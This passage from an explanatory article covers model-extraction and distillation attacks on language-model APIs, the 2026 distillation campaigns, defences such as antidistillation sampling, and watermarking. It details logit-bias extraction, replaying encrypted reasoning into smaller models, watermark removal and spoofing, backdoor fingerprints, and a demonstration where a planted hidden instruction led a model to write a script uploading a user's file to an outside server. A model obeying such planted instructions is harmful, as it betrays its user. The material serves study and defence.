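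The first two columns also reveal the last layer, up to a linear change. Suppose the true matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the first two prompts produce the internal numbers (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker's two columns are then W · G, where G has those internal numbers as its columns. He doesn't know G, so he can't separate it from W, but he can see how the tokens relate to each other. For example, C's row is the sum of A's and B's in both W and W · G.

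In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. They tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Once they had sent slightly more than 2,048 prompts, the drop appeared almost exactly at the 2,048th singular value. For the smallest GPT-2 model, they found a width of 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

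The companies' APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a particular word. The attackers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. If y is a returned log-probability and z an original score, then for a boosted token i and the reference token R,

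z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives every score relative to R. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 requests per prompt, although the researchers found ways to get several prompts' worth of scores from one request.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five of its models. Finding the width of the small model ada cost $1, and recovering its whole last layer cost $4. For the larger babbage, the costs were $2 and $12. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800, but did not extract the last layers, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

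The result mattered mainly as a warning, because the last layer is a small part of the model and the researchers saw no immediate practical use for it. However, the model's width does give a rival some idea of its total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers reported the attack, to block it or make it more expensive. The paper proposes several such changes, including removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. If an API hides log-probabilities but still lets customers set the bias, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the amount needed reveals its score. The attack is then about ten times as expensive. A developer can also mislead the attacker by adding random extra dimensions to the last layer,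 which the researchers did to make the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 numbers wide.

### What prevents exact recovery of large models

Extracting the layers before the last one is much harder. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, because those layers are not a simple matrix multiplication. They also list several reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't work on commercial language models.

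The attacks depend on changing an input by a tiny amount and measuring the effect. A language model accepts only whole tokens, so a customer can replace "aspirin" with "ibuprofen" but can't move a thousandth of the way from one to the other. Language models also often use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so there are no sudden changes in slope to find. They include other components that the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. An API returns scores with limited precision, if it returns them at all, and errors in recovering one layer carry over to the next.

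Size is also a barrier. A model with 70 billion weights is nearly 60,000 times as large as the network on which Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their method for finding signs. Some of these barriers may weaken. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, for example, Asselineau and colleagues presented an attack on networks that use functions other than ReLUs. But an attack on a leading language model would have to overcome all the barriers at once.

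Jagielski and colleagues proved a limit that better methods can't remove: a network can behave one way almost everywhere and differently in a region too small to find with any practical number of queries. With images whose pixels have 256 brightness levels, a network only 30 neurons wide could require about 10^24 queries. They also showed that checking whether two networks agree on every input is in general computationally intractable, even with both sets of weights.

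These are worst cases, but the contractor's backdoor in the hospital model is a practical example of the same problem. If the front clinic never sends his odd abbreviation, its copy could match the original on all 300,000 cases and still lack the backdoor. The rival would be better off without it, but an investigator who studied the copy to find the backdoor would be misled.

### Why withholding scores doesn't stop a copier

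A developer can make a model's answers less informative by rounding the probabilities, returning only the highest few, or returning only the label. How much this helps depends on what kind of copy the attacker wants.

Rounding an API's answers does little to protect a simple model unless the rounding is severe. If the API in the logistic regression example rounds to two decimal places, it returns 0.73 and 0.12, and the attacker calculates weights of 0.99 and −1.99 instead of 1 and −2. With one decimal place, the attacker gets about 0.85 and −2.20, and can improve these estimates by sending more queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on larger models of a similar kind. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

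Returning only labels made copying these models about a hundred times as expensive, but the total cost was still low. The researchers needed 26,000 queries on average to reach more than 99.9% agreement, which would cost $2.60 at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged at the time.

Rounding a model's scores, or hiding some of them, works better against attacks that need precise numbers than against copying by training. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that either would defeat their method of calculating a ReLU network's weights. But hiding most of the scores made almost no difference when they copied a model by training. They used a large image classifier, which its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, to label 1.3 million images, and trained new classifiers on the results. A copy trained on all 1,000 probabilities for each image had the correct label among its top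 five guesses 94.3% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a copy trained on only the five highest probabilities.

Someone copying a language model doesn't need its probabilities, because he can train a student model on the text of its answers. A discharge summary contains much more information than a label. If the front clinic's 300,000 summaries average 200 words each, it has 60 million words showing which details the model keeps, which it leaves out and how it phrases what it keeps. The hospital company can't round or withhold this text as it could probabilities.

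Even if a provider hides a model's probabilities, a customer can estimate them when the model chooses its words partly at random. By sending the same prompt 10,000 times and counting how often the answer begins with a particular word, the customer can estimate that word's probability to within about one percentage point. This is far too slow and imprecise to recover a large model's weights, but it can show how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

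The hospital company should still turn off token probabilities and logit bias for its summary service, because clinics have no use for them. This would make it harder to discover the model's width or carry out membership inference. The X-ray program is a more difficult case, because a radiologist may need to know whether the probability of pneumonia is 51% or 99%. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would probably preserve most of that information and make the weights harder to calculate, but a rival could still train a copy on the rounded answers.

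## Large-scale copying by distillation and how providers block it

A rival who can't calculate a large model's weights can still train a student model on its answers, as the front clinic did with the hospital company's summaries. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese AI firms of sending millions of requests to the leading American models to train their own models this way. The American companies have since changed how their services handle accounts and hidden reasoning.

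### What a student learns from

A student can learn from a teacher's answers, from its judgments about which answers are better, or from its reasoning, as OpenAI explains.

To use answers, the copier trains the student to predict each one token by token. For an answer of n tokens, training reduces the loss

L = −ln P(token 1 | prompt) − ln P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) − … − ln P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n−1)

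where P is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token that the student considered 10% likely adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most where it disagrees with the teacher.

To use the teacher's judgments, the copier has the student write several answers to the same prompt and asks the teacher to score them. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples. The method is useful for work such as discharge summaries, where no simple program can distinguish a good answer from a mediocre one.

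A student can learn more from an example that includes the teacher's reasoning than from the answer alone. Suppose a doctor asks whether a diabetic patient with a kidney filtration rate of 28 should keep taking metformin, and the teacher answers no. A student that sees only this answer could learn a wrong rule, such as that older patients should stop taking metformin, and might need many more cases to find the right one. If the teacher's reasoning includes the fact that doctors avoid the drug when the rate is below 30, the student can learn the rule from a single case.

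The Snyk paper on stealing reasoning traces cites an experiment that measured how much reasoning helps when one model is trained on another's outputs. Researchers sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a small open model on the answers. The small model then solved 68.4% of a standard set of maths problems. It solved 76.0% when the training data also included approximate reasoning, which another model had reconstructed from the answers and OpenAI's summaries of the hidden reasoning.

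OpenAI's own experiment, published on 20 November 2026, had a more mixed result. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool use that a customer normally sees. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and after this first stage it usually did better on cybersecurity tests.

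OpenAI then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy with the exact reasoning afterward did better only with the most computing power tested, while the other copy did better with less.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack skills. That is plausible, but the result also suggests that a copier who can afford further training may lose little by having only the visible output. Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a copier gains from distillation overall.

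### What it costs, and when it breaks the rules

Distillation can be very cheap compared with developing a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a provider charges $15 per million tokens, a copier would pay $240,000 for 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Answers to long programming tasks would cost many times more, but probably still far less than the original research.

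The copier also needs a pre-trained student model and enough chips to train it further. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on computing power. Anthropic argues that restricting chip exports therefore also limits distillation, but it has long supported such restrictions and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Some owners allow customers to distil their models. OpenAI, for example, offers business customers tools to do so, according to CNAS. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described the Chinese cases as breaches of contract, because the owners' terms of service forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model.

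Critics accuse Washington of a double standard. Asia Times reports that in July the American company Thinking Machines Lab said it had started the later training of its Inkling model with data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. American companies complain about the same technique, but their complaints also concern false accounts and broken terms. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so nobody needs false accounts to generate data with it.

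### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) is the most detailed company report. Anthropic says that three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models.

| Firm | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
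| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing that matched the firm's public product plans |

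Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the firms allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Google reported a single distillation campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to its models in ten days. Tom's Hardware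 adds that Moonshot allegedly saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to convert it back into text in new sessions.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes the July attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI first noticed a little activity on 1 July, then the 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. A search for related prompts led to more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It attributes a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether one group ran the whole campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

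The US government has made similar accusations. In an April memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese firms. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms in Anthropic's February account. The agencies estimate that the six firms had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

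China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the new claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the accusations as the start of a new round of American technology controls.

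Most of the published detail comes from companies that compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic explains what kinds of evidence it used and says other companies saw some of the same activity, but its February post doesn't include records an outsider could check. The US agencies can collect their own intelligence, so their advisory may be more than a summary of what the companies told them, but they also work for a government that is competing with China over AI.

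Outside researchers have confirmed that one of the alleged methods, replaying encrypted reasoning, worked, but not who used it on a large scale. The request counts don't show how much any Chinese model improved. Anthropic says the three firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but testing this would require knowing what was in the firms' training data or finding traces of the American models in the firms' own models.

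### How encrypted reasoning leaked

A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and storing it for every customer would be expensive. Anthropic and Google therefore did the same as OpenAI and left the encrypted blocks with the customer's software. Each block includes an authentication tag, a short string that the provider calculates from the block's contents with a secret key. If anyone alters the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject it.

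The tag showed that the provider had made the block, but not that the block belonged to the conversation it arrived in. According to the Snyk paper, each provider appeared to use one key for every block. The cryptographer Matthew Green had shown in May 2026 that customers could replay a block in another conversation, and he said the providers didn't acknowledge any security implications. In early July, the paper's researchers found that blocks also worked for other users and often for other models. Any Gemini model they tested could read another's reasoning. The same was true of Claude models, except that no other Claude model could read Fable 5's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read reasoning from every earlier GPT model tested.

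The hidden reasoning was therefore only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. Providers train their leading models heavily to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but often protect their small, cheap models less well. The researchers gave a block from Claude Opus 4.8 to the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and got Haiku to write out the contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because Anthropic's system decrypted the block for Haiku as it would for any valid request. The same approach worked at Google and OpenAI, though OpenAI's small model took more effort.

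Only the provider had the original reasoning, so the researchers couldn't compare the recovered text with it. They gave the models 120 competitive programming problems and compared the length of each recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. The two were close for most problems. This makes it unlikely that the small models had only summarised the reasoning, but a paraphrase or invented text of the right length would also have matched.

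Decoding was cheap enough for large-scale copying. The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720, not counting the cost of producing them. A copier could also have used blocks that other people had posted online, without sending any requests to the leading model. A provider that monitored only that model would not have detected this.

Many such blocks were available because developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents. The researchers collected 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. Using a language model to search them, they report finding 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Leaks appeared in 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the sessions. Some of the personal details belonged to people invented for AI tests, but sessions from real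 users contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

The leaks often happened when a user asked the agent to remove secrets from a session log before publishing it. The agent listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning, which was stored in the log as encrypted blocks. The user could then find nothing wrong in the cleaned text and publish the log with the secrets still in those blocks.

Attackers could also have used the blocks to plant instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers put a block containing a hidden instruction into a new conversation and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to edit a presentation. The model treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking and wrote a script that also uploaded the presentation to an outside server. A person or program that read only the visible conversation would not have found the instruction.

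### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

The researchers propose tying each block to the user and conversation it came from, and having the provider reject blocks made by a different model. In simplified form, the tag would be

tag = MAC(key; encrypted reasoning, user, conversation, model)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag. When a block comes back, the provider recalculates the tag using the details of the current request. If a different user has sent the block, or the same user has moved it to another conversation or model, the tags don't match and the provider discards the block.

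This would interfere with some useful features. Customers sometimes switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a task, and software often condenses a long conversation to save space. Either could make a legitimate block invalid. A provider could instead store the reasoning and give the customer only a random reference number, but it would have to pay for the storage.

The providers may not have adopted this design. All of them acknowledged the researchers' report, and by August the original attacks no longer worked. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI later confirmed that the attack paths were real and closed one that let a person replay another user's reasoning.

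OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the API links these models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning, and OpenAI has also restricted reuse of that reasoning across sessions and organisations.

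Even a perfect tag can't protect the reasoning completely. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so a customer can try to get the model to reveal it later in the same conversation. The researchers therefore consider encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden" and advise users never to rely on it to keep a secret.

### Finding the copiers

Providers also try to detect copying from patterns in traffic, since a single request rarely reveals it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Providers train classifiers to recognise these patterns, including attempts to get a model to write out its reasoning.

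Limits on individual accounts do little against someone who copies a model through thousands of accounts, because each account can send fewer requests than many ordinary customers do. On 24 and 25 July, the suspicious users of OpenAI's models sent an average of about four requests each. The 5,380 accounts that Anthropic linked to Moonshot averaged about 56 requests over ten days, or fewer than six a day.

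Providers therefore look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment method, related network addresses or synchronized requests. Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. It says it has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year, and that the number rose considerably over the summer. More copying or better detection could explain the rise.

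Legitimate customers can look much like a copying network. A hospital group might have forty accounts with one payment method, all sending notes in the same format when the wards discharge patients. eSecurity Planet warns that volume alone doesn't prove copying, since large businesses produce some of the same signals. A provider that bans accounts on weak evidence could cut off a hospital during the working day.

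Identity checks make it harder for a copier to open new accounts. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. The hospital company could check identities more easily than a general chatbot provider, because it has few customers and can ask each clinic for its medical registration. It could also compare each clinic's use with its size. The front clinic's 300,000 cases in three months would mean about 3,300 discharges a day, far more than any clinic could have.

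Resellers weaken these checks because the provider sees the reseller's accounts but not the person who wrote the request. When a provider bans one account, the reseller can replace it with another. According to the September advisory, the Chinese firms used the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, services that combine many models, and grey-market resellers ("transfer stations"). Some switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them, and tested whether a provider had altered its answers to hinder copying.

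A copier who can move between providers is easier to track if the providers share what they know. Anthropic gives other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities technical indicators, which are traces that help them recognise the same operation. OpenAI gave its findings from July to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. Sharing helps only after somebody has noticed the campaign, and only on services whose owners take part. In September, OpenAI was still working to extend the protections on its own services to versions of its models hosted by partners.

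### How far OpenAI's success rates fell

OpenAI also applies protections to individual requests. It trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still explaining their answers to ordinary customers. Classifiers check the inputs and outputs, including data that the model passes to tools. OpenAI tested these protections together by running automated attacks from six attacker models, which adapted to the system's responses.

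| What the attackers sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, and an adaptive test is more convincing than a fixed list of old attacks. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and each figure averages the results of all six attackers, so the best attacker may have done considerably better. The attackers were also programs, and people have beaten defences that automated searches could not, as in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

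Low success rates protect better against a copier, who needs many successes, than against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. If the rates apply to single attempts, collecting 10,000 examples of earlier reasoning would have taken about 18,500 attempts against the old safeguards and would take 5 million against the new ones. Collecting as many examples of current reasoning would now take about 1.1 million attempts. MiniMax's alleged campaign involved 13 million exchanges, so making this many attempts is possible, but millions of failures would give the provider many chances to notice the copier.

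A copier might instead go to another provider. Johnson reports that OpenAI says other companies' models have the same weakness. A fall in successful attacks on Astra doesn't show whether the copiers gave up or moved elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to follow the same campaigns across several providers.

An attacker could also buy other people's conversations with the model. A reseller that relays requests can see both the questions and the answers, and could save them and sell them as training data. The provider would see only ordinary customers asking ordinary questions, so a classifier that looks for extraction would have nothing suspicious to detect.

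The success rates also don't cover copying from visible answers, which requires no attack on the hidden reasoning. The student in OpenAI's experiment that saw only visible output still learned from the teacher, and after further training it did better than the other student in most of the reported conditions. Providers can change the visible output to make it less useful for training, but *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that the effect of such defences depended heavily on the task and that they were not enough to prevent copying in general. In one test, the student's coding ability did not suffer at all.

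## Making outputs harder to learn from and copies easier to prove

Copiers can get past a provider's checks on its customers by spreading their requests over thousands of accounts or buying other people's conversations. The provider can still alter its model's outputs so that a student model trained on them learns less, or mark the outputs so that it can later show what the student was trained on.

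### Antidistillation sampling

A language model picks each token partly at random, and often several tokens would do equally well. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to favour tokens that would make a student model worse at a chosen task, such as solving maths problems.

The provider doesn't have the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in:

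1. Before serving customers, it measures the proxy's loss on the task and calculates g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights w raises that loss fastest.
2. It makes a second proxy by moving the weights a tiny step ε in that direction, so the second proxy is slightly worse at the task.
3. For each possible next token, it compares the probabilities that the two proxies give:

Δ(token) = [ln P(token; w + εg) − ln P(token; w)] / ε

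4. It picks the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln P_teacher(token) / τ + λ · Δ(token))

Here τ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and λ is the strength of the defence. If the worse proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token tends to push a student towards the worse proxy. Comparing the two probabilities takes only two runs of the proxy for each token written. Simulating a training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow.

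Some invented numbers, with τ = 1, show what happens as the strength rises.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability with λ = 1 | Probability with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | 0 | 36% | 1% |
| "hence" | 40% | 1 | 64% | 19% |
| "fiber" | 0.001% | 5 | 0.1% | 79% |

At the lower strength, the model mostly swaps one sensible word for another, while at the higher one it writes nonsense. In one published example, from a setting at which the teacher got 82% of problems right, it correctly worked out how much a girl still needed for a wallet, then called her "Stingy Betty" for no reason. At 71%, an answer began with stray words and a claim that the model couldn't help with sales calculations, then solved the problem. At 28%, much of the text was gibberish.

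Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. Training on the teacher's outputs made the student worse, even though the teacher could still get 70% of the problems right. Making the teacher's output more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider doesn't have to guess the copier's model exactly. But nobody has shown that a small proxy works against a very large student.

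*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. Few customers would accept that loss in the teacher's accuracy, which also doesn't measure how annoying they would find text about Stingy Betty. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that developers of these defences should also measure whether the text is fluent and usable. The hospital company could not use the method, because doctors must be able to rely on every word of a discharge summary.

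### How copiers recover what they lost

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a copier who made slightly more effort. The altered outputs often contained repeated passages, and deleting these before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At the milder strengths of alteration, the copier recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by sending twice as many requests as there were problems and asking again when an answer was wrong. Honest customers would also have to ask again after a wrong answer, so the extra requests might not look suspicious.

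Some APIs let the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. When the researchers started every answer with the word "First", the student gained about five more percentage points. Anthropic has removed this feature from its recent models, but DeepSeek still offers it.

The copier can also keep training the student. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), students trained on outputs from antidistillation sampling did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered outputs, even when the defence had cut the teacher's accuracy by 30%. The damage lasted only when the defence was strong enough to cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, so the student had in effect learned from a very bad teacher.

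The same paper tested the reasoning summaries that providers show in place of the hidden reasoning. A weak model expanded the summaries and answers into plausible full reasoning, and a student model trained on the result. After reinforcement learning, this student did about as well as one trained on the real reasoning. This fits OpenAI's finding that a student with only visible output can catch up. The experiments covered only maths, and the students had at most 3 billion weights, so the results are weaker evidence about copying a leading model's programming skills.

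Paraphrasing is another countermeasure. Javaheri and colleagues expect it to work because rewriting often destroys subtle patterns in text, but their evidence comes from watermarks. They see more promise in detecting groups of related requests, and in refusing requests on whole subjects, such as advanced cyberattacks, where the provider can accept the inconvenience to customers.

Several 2026 methods try to reduce the downside for users. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the teacher's reasoning after it is finished. Students trained on the rewritten reasoning fell to about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to guessing. A variant that replaced only 30 tokens had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the few parts of the reasoning that matter most to a student, so that the copier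 is less likely to notice. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the text. Libon and colleagues point out that the first two methods were tested only against a copier who asks each question once and trains on the raw answers.

### How a watermark works

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it, and one way is to watermark the text. Before each token, the provider's software combines a secret key with one or more preceding tokens and uses the result to mark part of the vocabulary, say half, as favoured. It then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count the favoured tokens.

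Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 560 favoured ones. Unmarked text would contain about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is

z = (560 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 3.8

The probability that unmarked text would score this high, called the p-value, is about 1 in 13,000. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conservative formula, p = e^(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of tokens, g the observed share of favoured tokens and γ the share expected by chance. For the same text, this formula gives about 1 in 1,300.

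The watermark needs some freedom in word choice, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) explains. If a summary must include "penicillin", the model can't replace it with a word the watermark favours. Text full of drug names and doses therefore carries a weaker mark than a chatty email.

### When a student inherits the mark

A student trained on watermarked text learns to prefer the favoured tokens too. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect radioactivity. The inherited mark is usually faint, so the owner needs a lot of text to detect it. If only 51% of the student's tokens are favoured, reaching a z-score of 3.8 takes about 36,000 tokens.

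Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 100,000 instructions and answers, and varied how many came from a watermarked teacher. The table shows how much marked data was enough for a p-value below one in 100,000.

| What the owner has | No record of which outputs the copier used | A record of those outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | 5% | 1% |
| Only an API | About 10% | 1% |

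An owner who has the student's weights can feed marked text through the student and check which token it predicts at each point. This test is more sensitive than reading the student's own answers, because it recreates the contexts in which the student learned the mark. The API test took about 10,000 requests.

Watermarking a model's outputs does little harm to a student model trained on them, so a copier may not notice the watermark. In *TextSeal* (2026), three kinds of watermark all passed into the student models. Their accuracy ranged from 77.7% to 81.0%, compared with 78.8% for a student trained on unmarked text.

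Xu and colleagues adapted antidistillation sampling to strengthen the inherited mark. Their method mainly favours tokens to which a proxy student already assigns high probability, because a real student will probably learn those most easily. It lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy on maths problems. However, one in a hundred models that had not copied the teacher could still score as high, which is too many to support an accusation. The mark also weakened when only part of the training data carried it.

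### Removing or forging a watermark

Further fine-tuning weakens an inherited watermark but doesn't necessarily erase it. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student model again on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10^−15 to 10^−8, which is still strong evidence of the watermark.

Rewriting is more effective. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to remove two watermarks, including SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. The copier can paraphrase the training data with an ordinary tool. The copier can also compare the student before and after training to work out which tokens the watermark favours, then paraphrase the data to avoid them. The third method is to train on the marked data and lower the scores of those tokens when the student generates text. The table gives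 typical p-values from 30,000 tokens of the student's output.

| What the copier does | Basic favoured-token watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^−78 | 10^−28 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 10^−7 | 0.02 |
| Paraphrase that avoids favoured tokens | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Lowering the scores of favoured tokens | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The last method also left the student about as capable as before. In these tests, the mark depended on one preceding token. Basing the mark on more tokens makes its rule harder for a copier to work out, but also harder for the student to learn. When the rule depended on three preceding tokens, neither mark was detectable in the student, even with a million tokens.

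Merging, which means averaging the weights of two models with the same layout, should also dilute the mark if the other model doesn't have it. The amount of dilution would depend on the models and their proportions in the average, so an owner who expects copiers to merge models needs to test this separately.

A watermark can also implicate the wrong party. *DITTO: A Spoofing Attack Framework on Watermarked LLMs via Knowledge Distillation* (2025; unrelated to the file scanner of the same name) trains a student model on a teacher's watermarked text, isolates the pattern it inherits, and adds that pattern to another model's output. Someone could use this to make a rival's text look like the teacher's, or to contaminate data that the rival is likely to train on.

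Careless testing produces false accusations too. An owner often prompts the suspected model with marked text, and the model may repeat some of it. When Sander and colleagues didn't correct for this in the API test, models that had never trained on marked data got average p-values below 10^−30. Testers can correct for it by counting each combination of tokens only once and skipping those already in the prompt.

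Even a correct test shows only that marked text probably reached the student's training data. The student's developer may have downloaded web pages where other people had posted the teacher's answers, or paid workers who secretly used the teacher to write their answers. In either case, the developer has not necessarily opened a false account or broken the teacher's terms.

The owner could narrow down the source by giving each suspicious account its own key. If the student carries the mark of one account, its training data probably included that account's answers, although a reseller may have sold them on. But testing many keys makes a false match more likely. If the owner tries 5,000 keys on an innocent model, the chance that at least one reaches a z-score of 3.8 is about 30%. The owner therefore has to require a much higher score, and should set it before running the tests.

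### Secret questions and answers

A fingerprint here means a secret question and an unlikely answer that the owner trains the model to give. The hospital company might train its model to answer a case of "lantern-moth fever on ward 77Q" with "refer to the harbour clinic". If a competitor's product gives the same answer, it probably contains the company's weights. Suppose there are ten such pairs, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of matching each. If the matches are independent, the chance that it matches at least three is about one in 8 million.

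Such a fingerprint is technically a backdoor with a harmless effect, so research on backdoors gives some idea of how well it would last. Fine-tuning often leaves backdoors in place. Merging might dilute a fingerprint or preserve it, depending on how strongly the owner trained it in. Rewriting training data has no effect on someone who has stolen the weights, but a thief can block odd answers with a filter. The thief might also find the secret questions with a tool like Microsoft's scanner, because each has a fixed answer.

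Fingerprints are much less useful against distillation. The front clinic would never ask about lantern-moth fever, so its student model would not learn the answer, just as it would not learn the contractor's backdoor. A watermark is the better choice here because every ordinary answer carries some of it.

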